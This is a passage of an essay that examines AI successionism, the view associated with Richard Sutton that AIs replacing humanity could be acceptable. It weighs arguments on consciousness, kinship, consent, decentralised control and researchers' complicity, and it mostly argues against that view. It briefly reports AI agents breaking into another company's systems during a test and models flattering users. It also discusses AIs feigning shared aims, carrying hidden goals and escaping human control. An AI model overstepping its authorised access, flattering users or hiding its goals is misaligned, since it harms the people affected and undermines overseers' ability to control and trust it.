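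Scientific theories disagree about what makes a system conscious. According to some, any system that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer would have practically none, whatever program it ran. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems against 14 indicators drawn from several theories, mostly of the first kind. They judged that none of the systems was a strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Those systems are now old, and nobody has settled the dispute between the theories.

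A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty should matter to someone with no preference for humans. Suppose an all-human future is worth 100, and an all-AI future is worth 300 if the AIs are conscious and happy, and nothing if they feel nothing. Suppose also that they have a 50% chance of being conscious.

| Choice | AIs are conscious and happy | AIs feel nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
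| Keep an all-human future | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace humans now | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Let humans keep a tenth of the resources | 280 | 10 | 145 |
| Find out first, then choose | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Replacement is better than an all-human future if the chance that the successors are conscious is above one in three. Finding out whether they are conscious before replacing humans is better still, as long as the delay loses less than a quarter of the future's value. Stars will shine for trillions of years, so waiting a century matters little to someone who takes the long view.

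Shiller concedes that nobody may ever be able to find out. In that case, waiting is useless and replacement has the highest average. But sharing lowers the average by only 5 points and guarantees that somebody will be there to enjoy the future. The table also leaves out the possibility that AIs are conscious and miserable. If that outcome had a 10% chance and a value of −300, and the chance of happy AIs fell to 40%, the average for replacement would drop from 150 to 90, below the average for an all-human future.

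Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton on his podcast The Trajectory in 2024, accepts that a successor might not deserve to take over from humanity. He hopes for what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. He wants it to be conscious and to keep expanding "potentia", his word for all the powers by which life can survive and flourish. He regards a future with humans permanently in charge as a fantasy.

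It's unclear how to measure potentia, and simpler measures give absurd results. By one standard mathematical definition, random noise is the most complex thing there is. A universe with as much entropy as possible would be a thin gas. Faggella's sympathisers reply that he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, not proposing a quantity to maximise. They think that question is worth asking even if humans stay in charge.

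Faggella's standard has a practical advantage over Sutton's, because a successor can fail it. An unconscious AI that took over tomorrow would be a disaster by that standard, however intelligent it was.

### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the family version of the argument its best-known name in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to take over human culture and eventually set off into the universe on their own, while their makers quietly faded away like aged parents. The argument is roughly:

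1. AIs are humanity's offspring, because people make them and hand on their knowledge to them.
2. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them and eventually take their place.
3. So humanity should be glad when AIs do.

Sutton treats kinship with AIs as a matter of choice. If it is only a choice, it can't be evidence that the AIs will be good. Adoptive parents also choose kinship, and the obligations that follow are real, but they usually know something about the child first. Sutton is asking humanity to choose kinship with AIs that don't exist yet.

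He also uses the comparison to argue against human control of AI. In a remark that Slashdot reproduces, he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, because turning off a child means killing it. But a computer can save an AI, stop it and restart it later with nothing lost. That is closer to sending a child to bed, which parents do without asking the child's permission. Permanently deleting a conscious AI would be more serious.

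The comparison leaves out at least three things that make it safe for parents to welcome whatever children they get:

- Parents don't choose among all possible minds. Their genes, and a long evolutionary history, nearly always give them a child who becomes attached to people and can learn to care about them. Engineers can produce minds from a far wider range, and nobody knows how much of that range contains anything like affection.
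- Children grow up in a society that can restrain them. A violent young man is about as strong as other young men, and there are police, courts and neighbours. A superintelligence might have no equals except other AIs.
- Children don't normally push people out against their will. They take over as their parents retire and die, which would happen anyway. Moravec's parents fade away quietly, but nothing in the comparison explains why they would want to.

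The economist Robin Hanson, who also sees AIs as descendants, has a good reply to part of this. He argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Even without advanced AI, humanity's biological descendants would change. A European from the year 1000 would probably find today's Europeans godless and shocking, and people a thousand years from now may be at least as strange to us. So it is a mistake to compare AIs with a future full of people like ourselves, which was never a real alternative.

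Hanson is right that values will keep changing. But a thousand years of change spans more than thirty generations, in which parents raise their children and argue with them. If AI produced as much change in ten years, most people would have no part in it. Biological descendants would also still get hungry and have bodies that other people could hurt, which has probably helped keep human values within some limits.

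Patel doubts that kinship determines whether succession would be good. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet people who knew that the next generation would be Nazis would be very worried about handing over power. Even if Sutton is right that AIs are kin, people still need to know what they will be like.

Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. He said parents shouldn't decide that a son will be president and a daughter will run Intel, but they can teach both to be honest and to refuse to do harm, so that they behave decently if they ever become powerful. He suggested the same aim for AI. Sutton seemed fairly content with this, and added that change should be voluntary.

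The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk made a similar comparison in court, likening AI to a very smart child whose parents can't control it once it has grown up but can teach it to be honest and good. So the comparison appeals to people who dread succession as well as to people who welcome it, and it mostly supports work on alignment. The teaching may not work on AI, since it doesn't always work even when parents start with a human baby.

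In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher gives a better reason to want artificial descendants. He argues that making them could give people's own lives more meaning. One of his reasons is that they could provide a "collective afterlife", or human-like lives that continue after our own. Samuel Scheffler, the philosopher who made the idea well known, asked readers to imagine that everyone else would die 30 days after their own deaths. Many projects, such as research on a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. Artificial offspring could carry on such projects if humans died out. Humans would benefit from having these additional descendants, but that gives them no reason to want fewer human ones.

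Sutton asks people to feel something like parental love for machines, but some others who favour succession treat that love as a bias. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he has heard people at AI conferences complain that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

### Humanity's record

In his last argument, Sutton told Patel that the current situation is "pretty bad" and that humanity hasn't had a very good track record, though it may be the best thing there has been so far. He said people who think this will be more open to change. He also warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have their way because they were here first.

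He has plenty of evidence for the poor record. People have fought wars and kept slaves throughout recorded history, and they now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. The record also includes progress. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty do.

But a bad record doesn't show that the alternative is better. Patel answered with the example of Russia in the early 1900s, where someone could have been right that the tsar was ruling badly and that the country needed change, but the change that came brought the Bolsheviks to power. Patel would have wanted to know what kind of change it was before supporting it.

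The argument also undermines itself a little, because if humans are too cruel and foolish to run the future, it is odd to trust them to design the beings that will run it. Sutton could reply that people often make things better than themselves, such as a fair constitution written by quarrelsome politicians or a chess program that plays better than its programmers. But people can check a constitution by reading it and a chess program by playing against it, and they have no comparable test for a superintelligence's character.

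People can give up the idea that humans are entitled to control the whole future and still insist on not being killed.

A *Wall Street Journal* essayist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He said that most species eventually go extinct, and that humans are the most interesting part of the universe right now but may not always be. In Slashdot's extract from the essay, he adds that if humans really "were holding the universe back" from being as good as possible, "I think it would be OK".

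Sutton's statement is conditional. He didn't say that humans are holding the universe back, that AIs will kill them, or that he hopes they will. But the question was about AIs wiping people out, so his "OK" covers mass killing, which Shiller's proposal excludes. It is also nearly the verdict that Williams attributed to his aliens.

Nobody knows what the best possible universe is, so it would be hard to show that humans stood in its way. It would be easy to claim, though, because the AIs that wanted humans gone would presumably be the ones deciding. Something can also be interesting without being good, as the Thirty Years' War was. And humans live on one small planet, so their existence alone could hardly hold back the rest of the universe. They could hold it back by keeping the AIs under control, but ending that control would solve the problem without anyone having to die.

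### Better forests

In 2026 the blogger L Rudolf L attacked this way of thinking with a parable about a forest. A stranger tells a man enjoying a walk in the woods that a far more forest-like forest is possible, with plastic plants and drones providing more greenness and more birds. The man says he likes real plants because they grow, smell nice and have bugs living in them. The stranger replies that plastic plants could have more of all those properties, and that the man's attachment to real forests is backward. Rudolf argues that nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, so an improver who works from a list may destroy what it left out. He thinks the same is true of love and happiness.

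His critics replied that plastic was a poor choice of improvement because it is obviously worse. People could imagine a forest that really was better, with trees as tall as redwoods that were easy to climb, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no biting insects. The critics also argued that if a forest can get worse, it can surely get better, and today's forests have already got worse. Loggers have cut down about 95% of California's old-growth coast redwoods, and an imported fungus all but wiped out the American chestnut.

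The critics are right that the parable doesn't rule out improvement, but it does show why the person who loves the forest should still be there to judge. If that person finds the new forest dead and quiet, they can ask for the old one back, as long as it is still standing. One critic wanted the better forest to exist somewhere, without replacing every forest on Earth. Applied to AI, that is an argument for new kinds of mind alongside humans. If those minds replaced humans, the people who could have noticed what was missing would be gone.

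### The successors people are likely to get

Most of these arguments are about what a succession could be like. Shiller describes beings that people have designed to be kind and happy, and that take over slowly with everyone's agreement. Faggella describes a successor that has passed a test. A reader can agree that such a succession would be good and still expect the actual one to be terrible.

Shiller's second premise, that designers could easily leave out bad traits, looks doubtful on present evidence. People have trained models that flatter their users, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. These faults are minor compared with human cruelty, and developers may learn to prevent them. But a company that can't yet keep an AI within its authorised limits isn't close to designing beings without bad traits.

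Competition also affects which AIs people build. Customers pay for systems that do their work, and a company earns no more because its system is happy. A successor from this market would be very capable, because companies compete on capability. Whether it would also be conscious, happy and kind would depend largely on luck, unless someone deliberately designed it to be.

Capability doesn't guarantee that the successors would last. Mules are hardier than horses, but they are almost always sterile. If they replaced every horse and donkey, mules would die out too within about 50 years. AIs could similarly be good enough at today's tasks to push humans aside but lack something that a civilisation needs in the long run, and nobody would be left to supply it.

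Sutton argues that succession is inevitable because nobody can organise the world well enough to prevent it. If he is right, a good succession is less likely. Shiller's version needs somebody to choose the right design, keep other designs from spreading, and wait several generations while the human population shrinks with people's consent. It is hard to see who could organise that if nobody can organise the world well enough to prevent succession.

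People who hope for a good succession have their own reason to fear a bad one. An unconscious AI that took over the Earth and spread to other stars would use up the energy and materials that happy successors would need, and it would have no reason to make room for them later.

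## What the belief permits researchers to do

Sutton's advice is milder than his forecast. He tells people not to resist succession, to plan for it realistically, and to cooperate with AIs instead of putting them under central control. He would treat some AIs as citizens, and he wants any change to be voluntary. Nothing in this advice calls for dropping safety work or forcing AI on anybody, but someone who believes that succession is certain and good could easily draw those conclusions. Sutton calls philosophy a hobby and says he spends his days "in the scientific trenches", according to BetaKit's report on his 2025 Upper Bound keynote, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

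### Cooperation without a centre

In that keynote Sutton compared governing AI with governing people. His argument was roughly this:

1. People have different goals, and they do best when they pursue those goals in ways that also benefit one another.
2. Attempts to control people from the centre, for example by restricting speech or imposing tariffs and sanctions, come from fear and get in the way of this.
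3. Calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals also come from fear, and the arguments for them are "eerily similar".
4. So people should seek decentralised cooperation with AIs too.

In Shanghai that September, he said that decentralised cooperation was a sturdier alternative to a common purpose and could help both humans and AI flourish, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government.

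The first premise has strong support. A baker and a customer can disagree about religion and politics and both still gain from the sale of a loaf. But a good deal of central control supports their cooperation. Inspectors check the bakery for rats, and a court will hear the case if the baker sells chalk as flour. Sutton admits that humans often "suck" at cooperation, which is one reason they have inspectors and courts.

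In the abstract of his 2026 talk, Sutton objects to central control "based on fear/safety", as if the two were the same. But people can want safety without being afraid, as a driver might when having the brakes checked. Fear can also be reasonable, as it was when cities that had burned down began to regulate house building.

Sutton also distrusts this particular fear because he thinks it is exaggerated. He told BetaKit that AI "doomers" were "out of line", and he worries that people will make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems. In Shanghai he added that some organisations and people stoke the fear because they benefit from it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have also won the Turing Award, think the danger is serious. They disagree with Sutton about a matter of fact, which a general preference for decentralisation can't settle.

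Of his examples of central control, limiting everyone's computing power would need some kind of authority, but aligning AI with people's goals wouldn't necessarily. If a million people each had an AI that did what its owner wanted, those AIs would have a million different sets of goals. Leaving AI alone doesn't guarantee decentralisation, either. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and their executives decide what those models will be like. Somebody who dislikes concentrated power has reason to worry about those companies as well as governments, and a law that made the companies admit outside inspectors would spread power more widely.

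Sutton's own forecast also weakens the comparison between people and AIs. People cooperate partly because they need each other and because no single person can overpower everyone else. Sutton expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time. If he is right, the balance that makes cooperation attractive to both sides will not last, and AIs would need some other reason to cooperate.

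### AIs as citizens

Sutton's proposal to treat some AIs as citizens doesn't require them to be perfectly aligned. Rifat reports that Sutton thought people could live peacefully with AIs whose goals differed from their own, much as they do with one another. But Rifat doesn't report a test for telling a citizen from a tool such as a self-driving car.

An AI with citizenship would still be subject to control, just as human citizens need a licence to fly an airliner and go to prison for robbing a bank. AI citizenship would also raise problems that human citizenship doesn't. If every AI citizen had a vote, the owner of a large data centre could run a million extra copies the week before an election. A fairly central body would have to decide which copies counted and keep a register of them.

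### Change that people choose

Sutton told Patel that making change voluntary was "a very important point". But he also thinks most people have little influence on what happens, and a change isn't voluntary for people who have no say in it.

Nobody has asked most of the world's 8.2 billion people what they think. In one of the few relevant polls, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. 64% said that developers should not build it until it has proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. The result doesn't suggest that people are volunteering for this transition, though another pollster might have got a different number by asking differently, and Americans are only about 4% of humanity.

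Some of the changes Sutton expects could be voluntary. People could choose whether to have a brain implant, for example, but each person's choice would affect other people's. If nine out of ten applicants for a job had implants that doubled their working speed, the tenth could still refuse the operation but would be at a disadvantage, roughly as people are today if they live without a telephone.

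Replacement is different, because a truly voluntary one would almost certainly be incomplete. Suppose that 99% of people decided to have no children and leave the world to AIs. The other 1% would be 82 million people, and they could keep having children indefinitely. Humanity would end only if somebody overruled them. So Sutton's condition, if he means it strictly, rules out the extinction he has said might be OK.

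Individuals can't opt out of a change in who governs. People who voted against a government still have to live under it, and they accept this partly because they can vote again in a few years. A majority could perhaps legitimately hand power to AIs if it could later take that power back, but succession as Sutton describes it doesn't allow for that.

### "Somebody else would build it"

Death is inevitable, but a doctor who poisons a 90-year-old patient has still committed murder. Likewise, a person who brings about succession this year may still be doing wrong, even if it is certain to happen one day.

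Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that for someone who thinks death itself is the bad thing, it doesn't matter much when people die. This is true in a limited sense, since everyone dies exactly once. But on that view the doctor has done the patient very little harm, which is a good reason to think death is bad mostly because of the life it takes away.

Researchers also have a more specific excuse, that a colleague will do the same work if they refuse. The philosopher Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took this kind of excuse more seriously than most people do. His example is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover judges actions by their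 consequences, so he can't simply answer that the work is wrong whoever does it. But he also sees that the same excuse would cover working as a hired killer, because somebody else would always do it.

Glover separates the claim that one person makes no difference from the claim that one person makes only a small difference. He attacks the second with a story about a village where 100 people are eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concludes that when many small contributions add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

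The same reasoning works for AI research. Suppose that AI will one day replace humans and that this will end human life. With 8.2 billion people alive, each day by which it comes sooner costs about 22 million years of life:

8.2 billion × 1 day ÷ 365.25 days per year ≈ 22 million years.

If 10,000 researchers bring the transition forward by a year, each one's share is about 53 minutes. Few people would miss 53 minutes at the end of their lives, but across the whole population the loss adds up to about 820,000 years, or 10,000 lives of 82 years.

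One researcher may have the crucial idea while the other 9,999 make no difference. Glover accepts that some cases are like this. In an election, for example, a vote affects who wins only if it is decisive. But the researchers don't know in advance which of them will have the idea. If each has an equal chance of being the one who brings replacement forward by a year, the expected loss from each one's work is again about 820,000 years.

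The loss falls to zero only if a colleague was certain to have done the same work on the same day. If the chance of that is only 90%, and the work would otherwise have taken one day longer, the expected loss is still about 2.2 million years. Sutton's argument for inevitability doesn't establish this certainty, because it implies only that someone would do the work eventually, and his own range of dates for human-level AI covers thirty years. Employers also don't behave as if leading researchers were interchangeable. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million each.

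Earlier benefits could offset the harm of an earlier replacement. Suppose the same research brought both AI's replacement of humanity and a cure for every cause of death forward by one day. The roughly 170,000 people who would have died that day would instead live until the replacement. With a constant population of 8.2 billion, their extra years would make up for everybody else's lost day only if the replacement came more than about 130 years after the cure. A sick person might reasonably want to take that chance. The calculation also leaves out less dramatic benefits, such as pleasanter work and better schools, and it changes completely if AI can bring the cures without the replacement.

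Someone who values the successors will want to count their lives too. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that AIs could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxies even if they drove humans to extinction, so the future might keep much of its value. If so, starting a day earlier would be a gain, but a tiny one for a civilisation that could last for billions of years. Anyone who hopes for such a civilisation should care much more about which AIs start it than about how soon they do.

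### What else a refusal does

A familiar reply to the weapons scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps. The scientist can say he is asking only about people whom someone equally qualified would replace, and if everyone in that position took the job, the result would be the same as if he alone did.

Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job give better reasons against it. The scientist could do something more useful with his time, whereas the next candidate might not. His colleagues may think a little better of weapons research if he accepts, and a little worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

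Such effects can build on themselves. When people start selling a currency, confidence in it drops and more people sell, which Glover calls a spiral. Refusals can spread in the same way, because leaving a project is easier for the tenth person than for the first. Kate Adamala's decision to give up her work on a mirror cell probably impressed other biologists more than a warning from someone with nothing to give up.

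Because Sutton is famous, the excuse that one person makes no difference is unusually weak in his case. Glover says that most people's choices attract little notice, but that it could have mattered enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell had gone against the crowd. Sutton has a Turing Award and a full hall waiting to hear him, so his position is closer to Russell's than to an obscure scientist's.

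The excuse may be a good one for somebody else. Glover imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family to feed and almost no chance of another job, and accepts that the side effects might then favour taking the work. He also thinks people who find the excuse sound should sometimes keep quiet about it.

Many people would reject Glover's whole approach. He quotes the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. By that principle, a researcher who thinks a project is evil should refuse to join it even if the refusal changes nothing. Glover suspects that people who reason like this put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Perhaps some do, but most of us would still rather not work with a former hired killer who explained that someone else would have taken the job.

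AI researchers who worry about safety often say that they work at a leading company because whoever took their place would be less careful. This is a better argument than the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, since it claims that their presence makes things better. It fails if they end up doing what the replacement would have done. Glover warned about a similar plan, in which a weapons scientist takes the job and deliberately works slowly. He thought that years of constant pretence might damage the scientist's honesty in the rest of his life.

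### Deciding for everybody

A surgeon who is certain that an operation would save a patient's life is still not allowed to perform it if the patient understands the choice and refuses. So even proof that succession would be good for everyone would not automatically give researchers permission to bring it about.

Surgery requires the patient's consent, but public decisions can't require everyone's, because a single landowner could then stop any railway. Governments therefore overrule some people for the benefit of others, but within limits. They may take a landowner's field if they pay for it, but not the landowner's life. If 60% of humanity voted for replacement, about 3.3 billion people would not have voted for it, and the majority would have no more right to kill them than a majority of villagers has to kill the rest of the village.

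Most AI researchers aren't trying to kill anyone, so the harder question is about risk. Decker observes that people endanger one another all the time. A driver may run someone over, and a person with flu may infect someone who dies of it. He concludes that imposing a risk of death can't be wrong in itself, and that the argument has to be about how large the risk is.

He's right that the size of the risk matters. On American roads, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so a ten-mile journey carries roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of a death. A 1% chance of killing everybody amounts to 82 million deaths on average. But the small risk isn't all that makes driving acceptable. Drivers need licences and insurance, most of the people they endanger also benefit from roads, and voters can lower the speed limit. A company that trains a dangerous AI imposes its risk on people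 in countries where it pays no tax and has no customers.

It isn't obvious who could permit such a risk. According to a contributor to *Principles for the AGI Race*, going ahead in the United States would seem acceptable if experts broadly agreed that, with certain precautions, AIs probably wouldn't just pretend to share their developers' aims, and if only a tiny and fairly unreasonable minority still objected. Even then, the contributor would want the United States to try for some kind of deal with China first. It would be much worse if a company kept its safety case secret, so that only its own staff and about ten government-chosen advisers had studied it properly.

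That is a sensible test for a technical danger, because experts can estimate the chance that an AI will kill people. But consent also involves whether people should want to hand over the future to it, and experts have no special authority on that question.

A mistake here might also be impossible to correct. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people today have no right to make such a large decision for every human who might have lived later. It doesn't rule out ever handing over power, but says humanity should first become wiser, individually and collectively. Later generations could still choose a handover after thinking about it, but they couldn't undo one made by this generation.

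Delay can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as someone who dies of a cancer that AI might have cured by then. This is a serious objection to stopping all AI research, but a weaker one to holding back only the systems that might take over, since a medical AI doesn't need that kind of power to help doctors.

Sutton links resistance to succession with dislike of change, but *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* argues that someone can look forward to a very strange future and still object to being killed. Opinions on gay marriage and civil rights changed enormously within people's lifetimes, partly because living people changed their minds.

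### Safety work on Sutton's own terms

A researcher might reason that nobody can control a superintelligence forever, that controlling a thinking being is wrong, and that safety work is therefore either pointless or cruel. Sutton's remarks encourage both premises, but the conclusion conflicts with his own position.

Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes and that people should try to make the future good. Avoiding the bad outcomes requires finding out which kinds of AI lead to them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* criticizes people for moving from the claim that some form of succession might be desirable to the claim that whatever form arrives by default will be good. A researcher who drops safety work because succession is welcome makes the same move, and Sutton's remark doesn't support the second claim.

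Control can be useful even if it is temporary. A driving instructor's second brake pedal is useful even though the pupil will drive without it after passing the test. The more certain it is that people will eventually lose control of AI, the more it matters what the AI is like when they do.

The complaint about injustice deserves more respect. If some AIs are conscious and have interests, a researcher could wrong them by deleting them or by training them to enjoy servitude. But finding out what somebody is like before giving them power isn't slavery. People remain free when a bank checks their records before letting them handle money.

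If some AIs are tools, as Sutton's exception for self-driving cars suggests, and others could be citizens, people need a way to tell them apart. Otherwise they might free the tools or enslave the potential citizens. They would have to study what an AI wants, whether it can suffer and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Safety researchers already work on the last question, and fewer researchers study the first two.

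Decentralised cooperation also needs trustworthy AIs. Sutton is right that alignment needn't be perfect, since people can get along with neighbours whose politics they hate. But getting along does depend on neighbours not stealing from each other, so AIs with goals of their own would at least have to keep agreements and leave other people's property alone. Making sure that they do is an alignment problem, though a smaller one than making them share every human value.

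If Sutton is right that a returning copy of an AI could carry hidden goals, AIs would need safety work too. An AI would need much the same methods to check its copy as a human would need to check the AI. Sutton also told BetaKit he fears that people will automatically believe the output of today's language models, although the models make mistakes.

His view counts against the kind of safety work that aims to keep every AI permanently obedient, whatever it turns out to be. It may also lead someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated to spend less on safety than Bengio would, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to spend nothing.

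### How many researchers agree

Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people who want humanity to get out of the way are a small group. In the extract on Slashdot, he adds that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence" and that AI researchers often talk this way at dinners and parties. The essay calls the view a niche position with influential believers.

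Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) makes this view sound more common. Its reporter attended an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella organised in New York in September 2025 to discuss his idea of a worthy successor. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Vox calls this "not a fringe view".

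But the guests disagreed with each other. Some wanted to improve humans with technology and keep some version of humanity going, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. One biologist was excited about merging humans with AI but expected only a select group to make it through. Attending doesn't prove agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to say that AI should remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that even Faggella thinks few people hold the opposing view.

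Neither Lanier nor Vox gives a number, and a few employees at one event can't show what thousands of their colleagues think. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues doesn't answer the question either. It asked how likely various outcomes were and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one, so a researcher who thought extinction would be fine had no obvious way to say so. The evidence supports little more than the claim that some influential people hold the belief.

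### A comfortable belief

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who also helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment, tries to explain why the view attracts people who build AI. He says that most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, which is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass the human achievements they admire, and they don't want to end up on the wrong side of history.

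An idea that relieves this discomfort has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it's true. Kulveit thinks a successful one will let AI researchers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of this. It presents a possible catastrophe as an achievement, and it draws on ideas people already find attractive, such as the belief that progress is good and the hope of extending moral concern to new kinds of beings. Kulveit acknowledges that some rival ideas are more popular, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it's better if the good guys build AI first.

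He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and to grow as such AI gets nearer. Somebody could test this by asking AI researchers, other computer scientists and an unrelated group such as dentists the same questions, then repeating the survey a few years later. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because people who already like the idea of artificial successors may be more likely to go into AI.

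Kulveit's explanation doesn't show whether the view is true. A person may believe something because it is comforting and still be right, as a nervous passenger usually is about the plane landing safely. The other side's view could be explained in a similar way, since people who fear AI may enjoy feeling that they have noticed a danger everyone else has missed, and some earn a living from warning about it. Sutton makes this kind of argument when he remarks that certain people benefit from the fear, and it is no better as a refutation than Kulveit's would be.

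If AI researchers would find succession attractive whether or not it was good, the number of them who welcome it is poor evidence that it is good. Likewise, when an employee of a safety organisation says that the danger is enormous, that is poor evidence that it is. Their arguments should be judged on their merits, and a researcher whose argument justifies keeping a well-paid and fascinating job has particular reason to let someone else check it.
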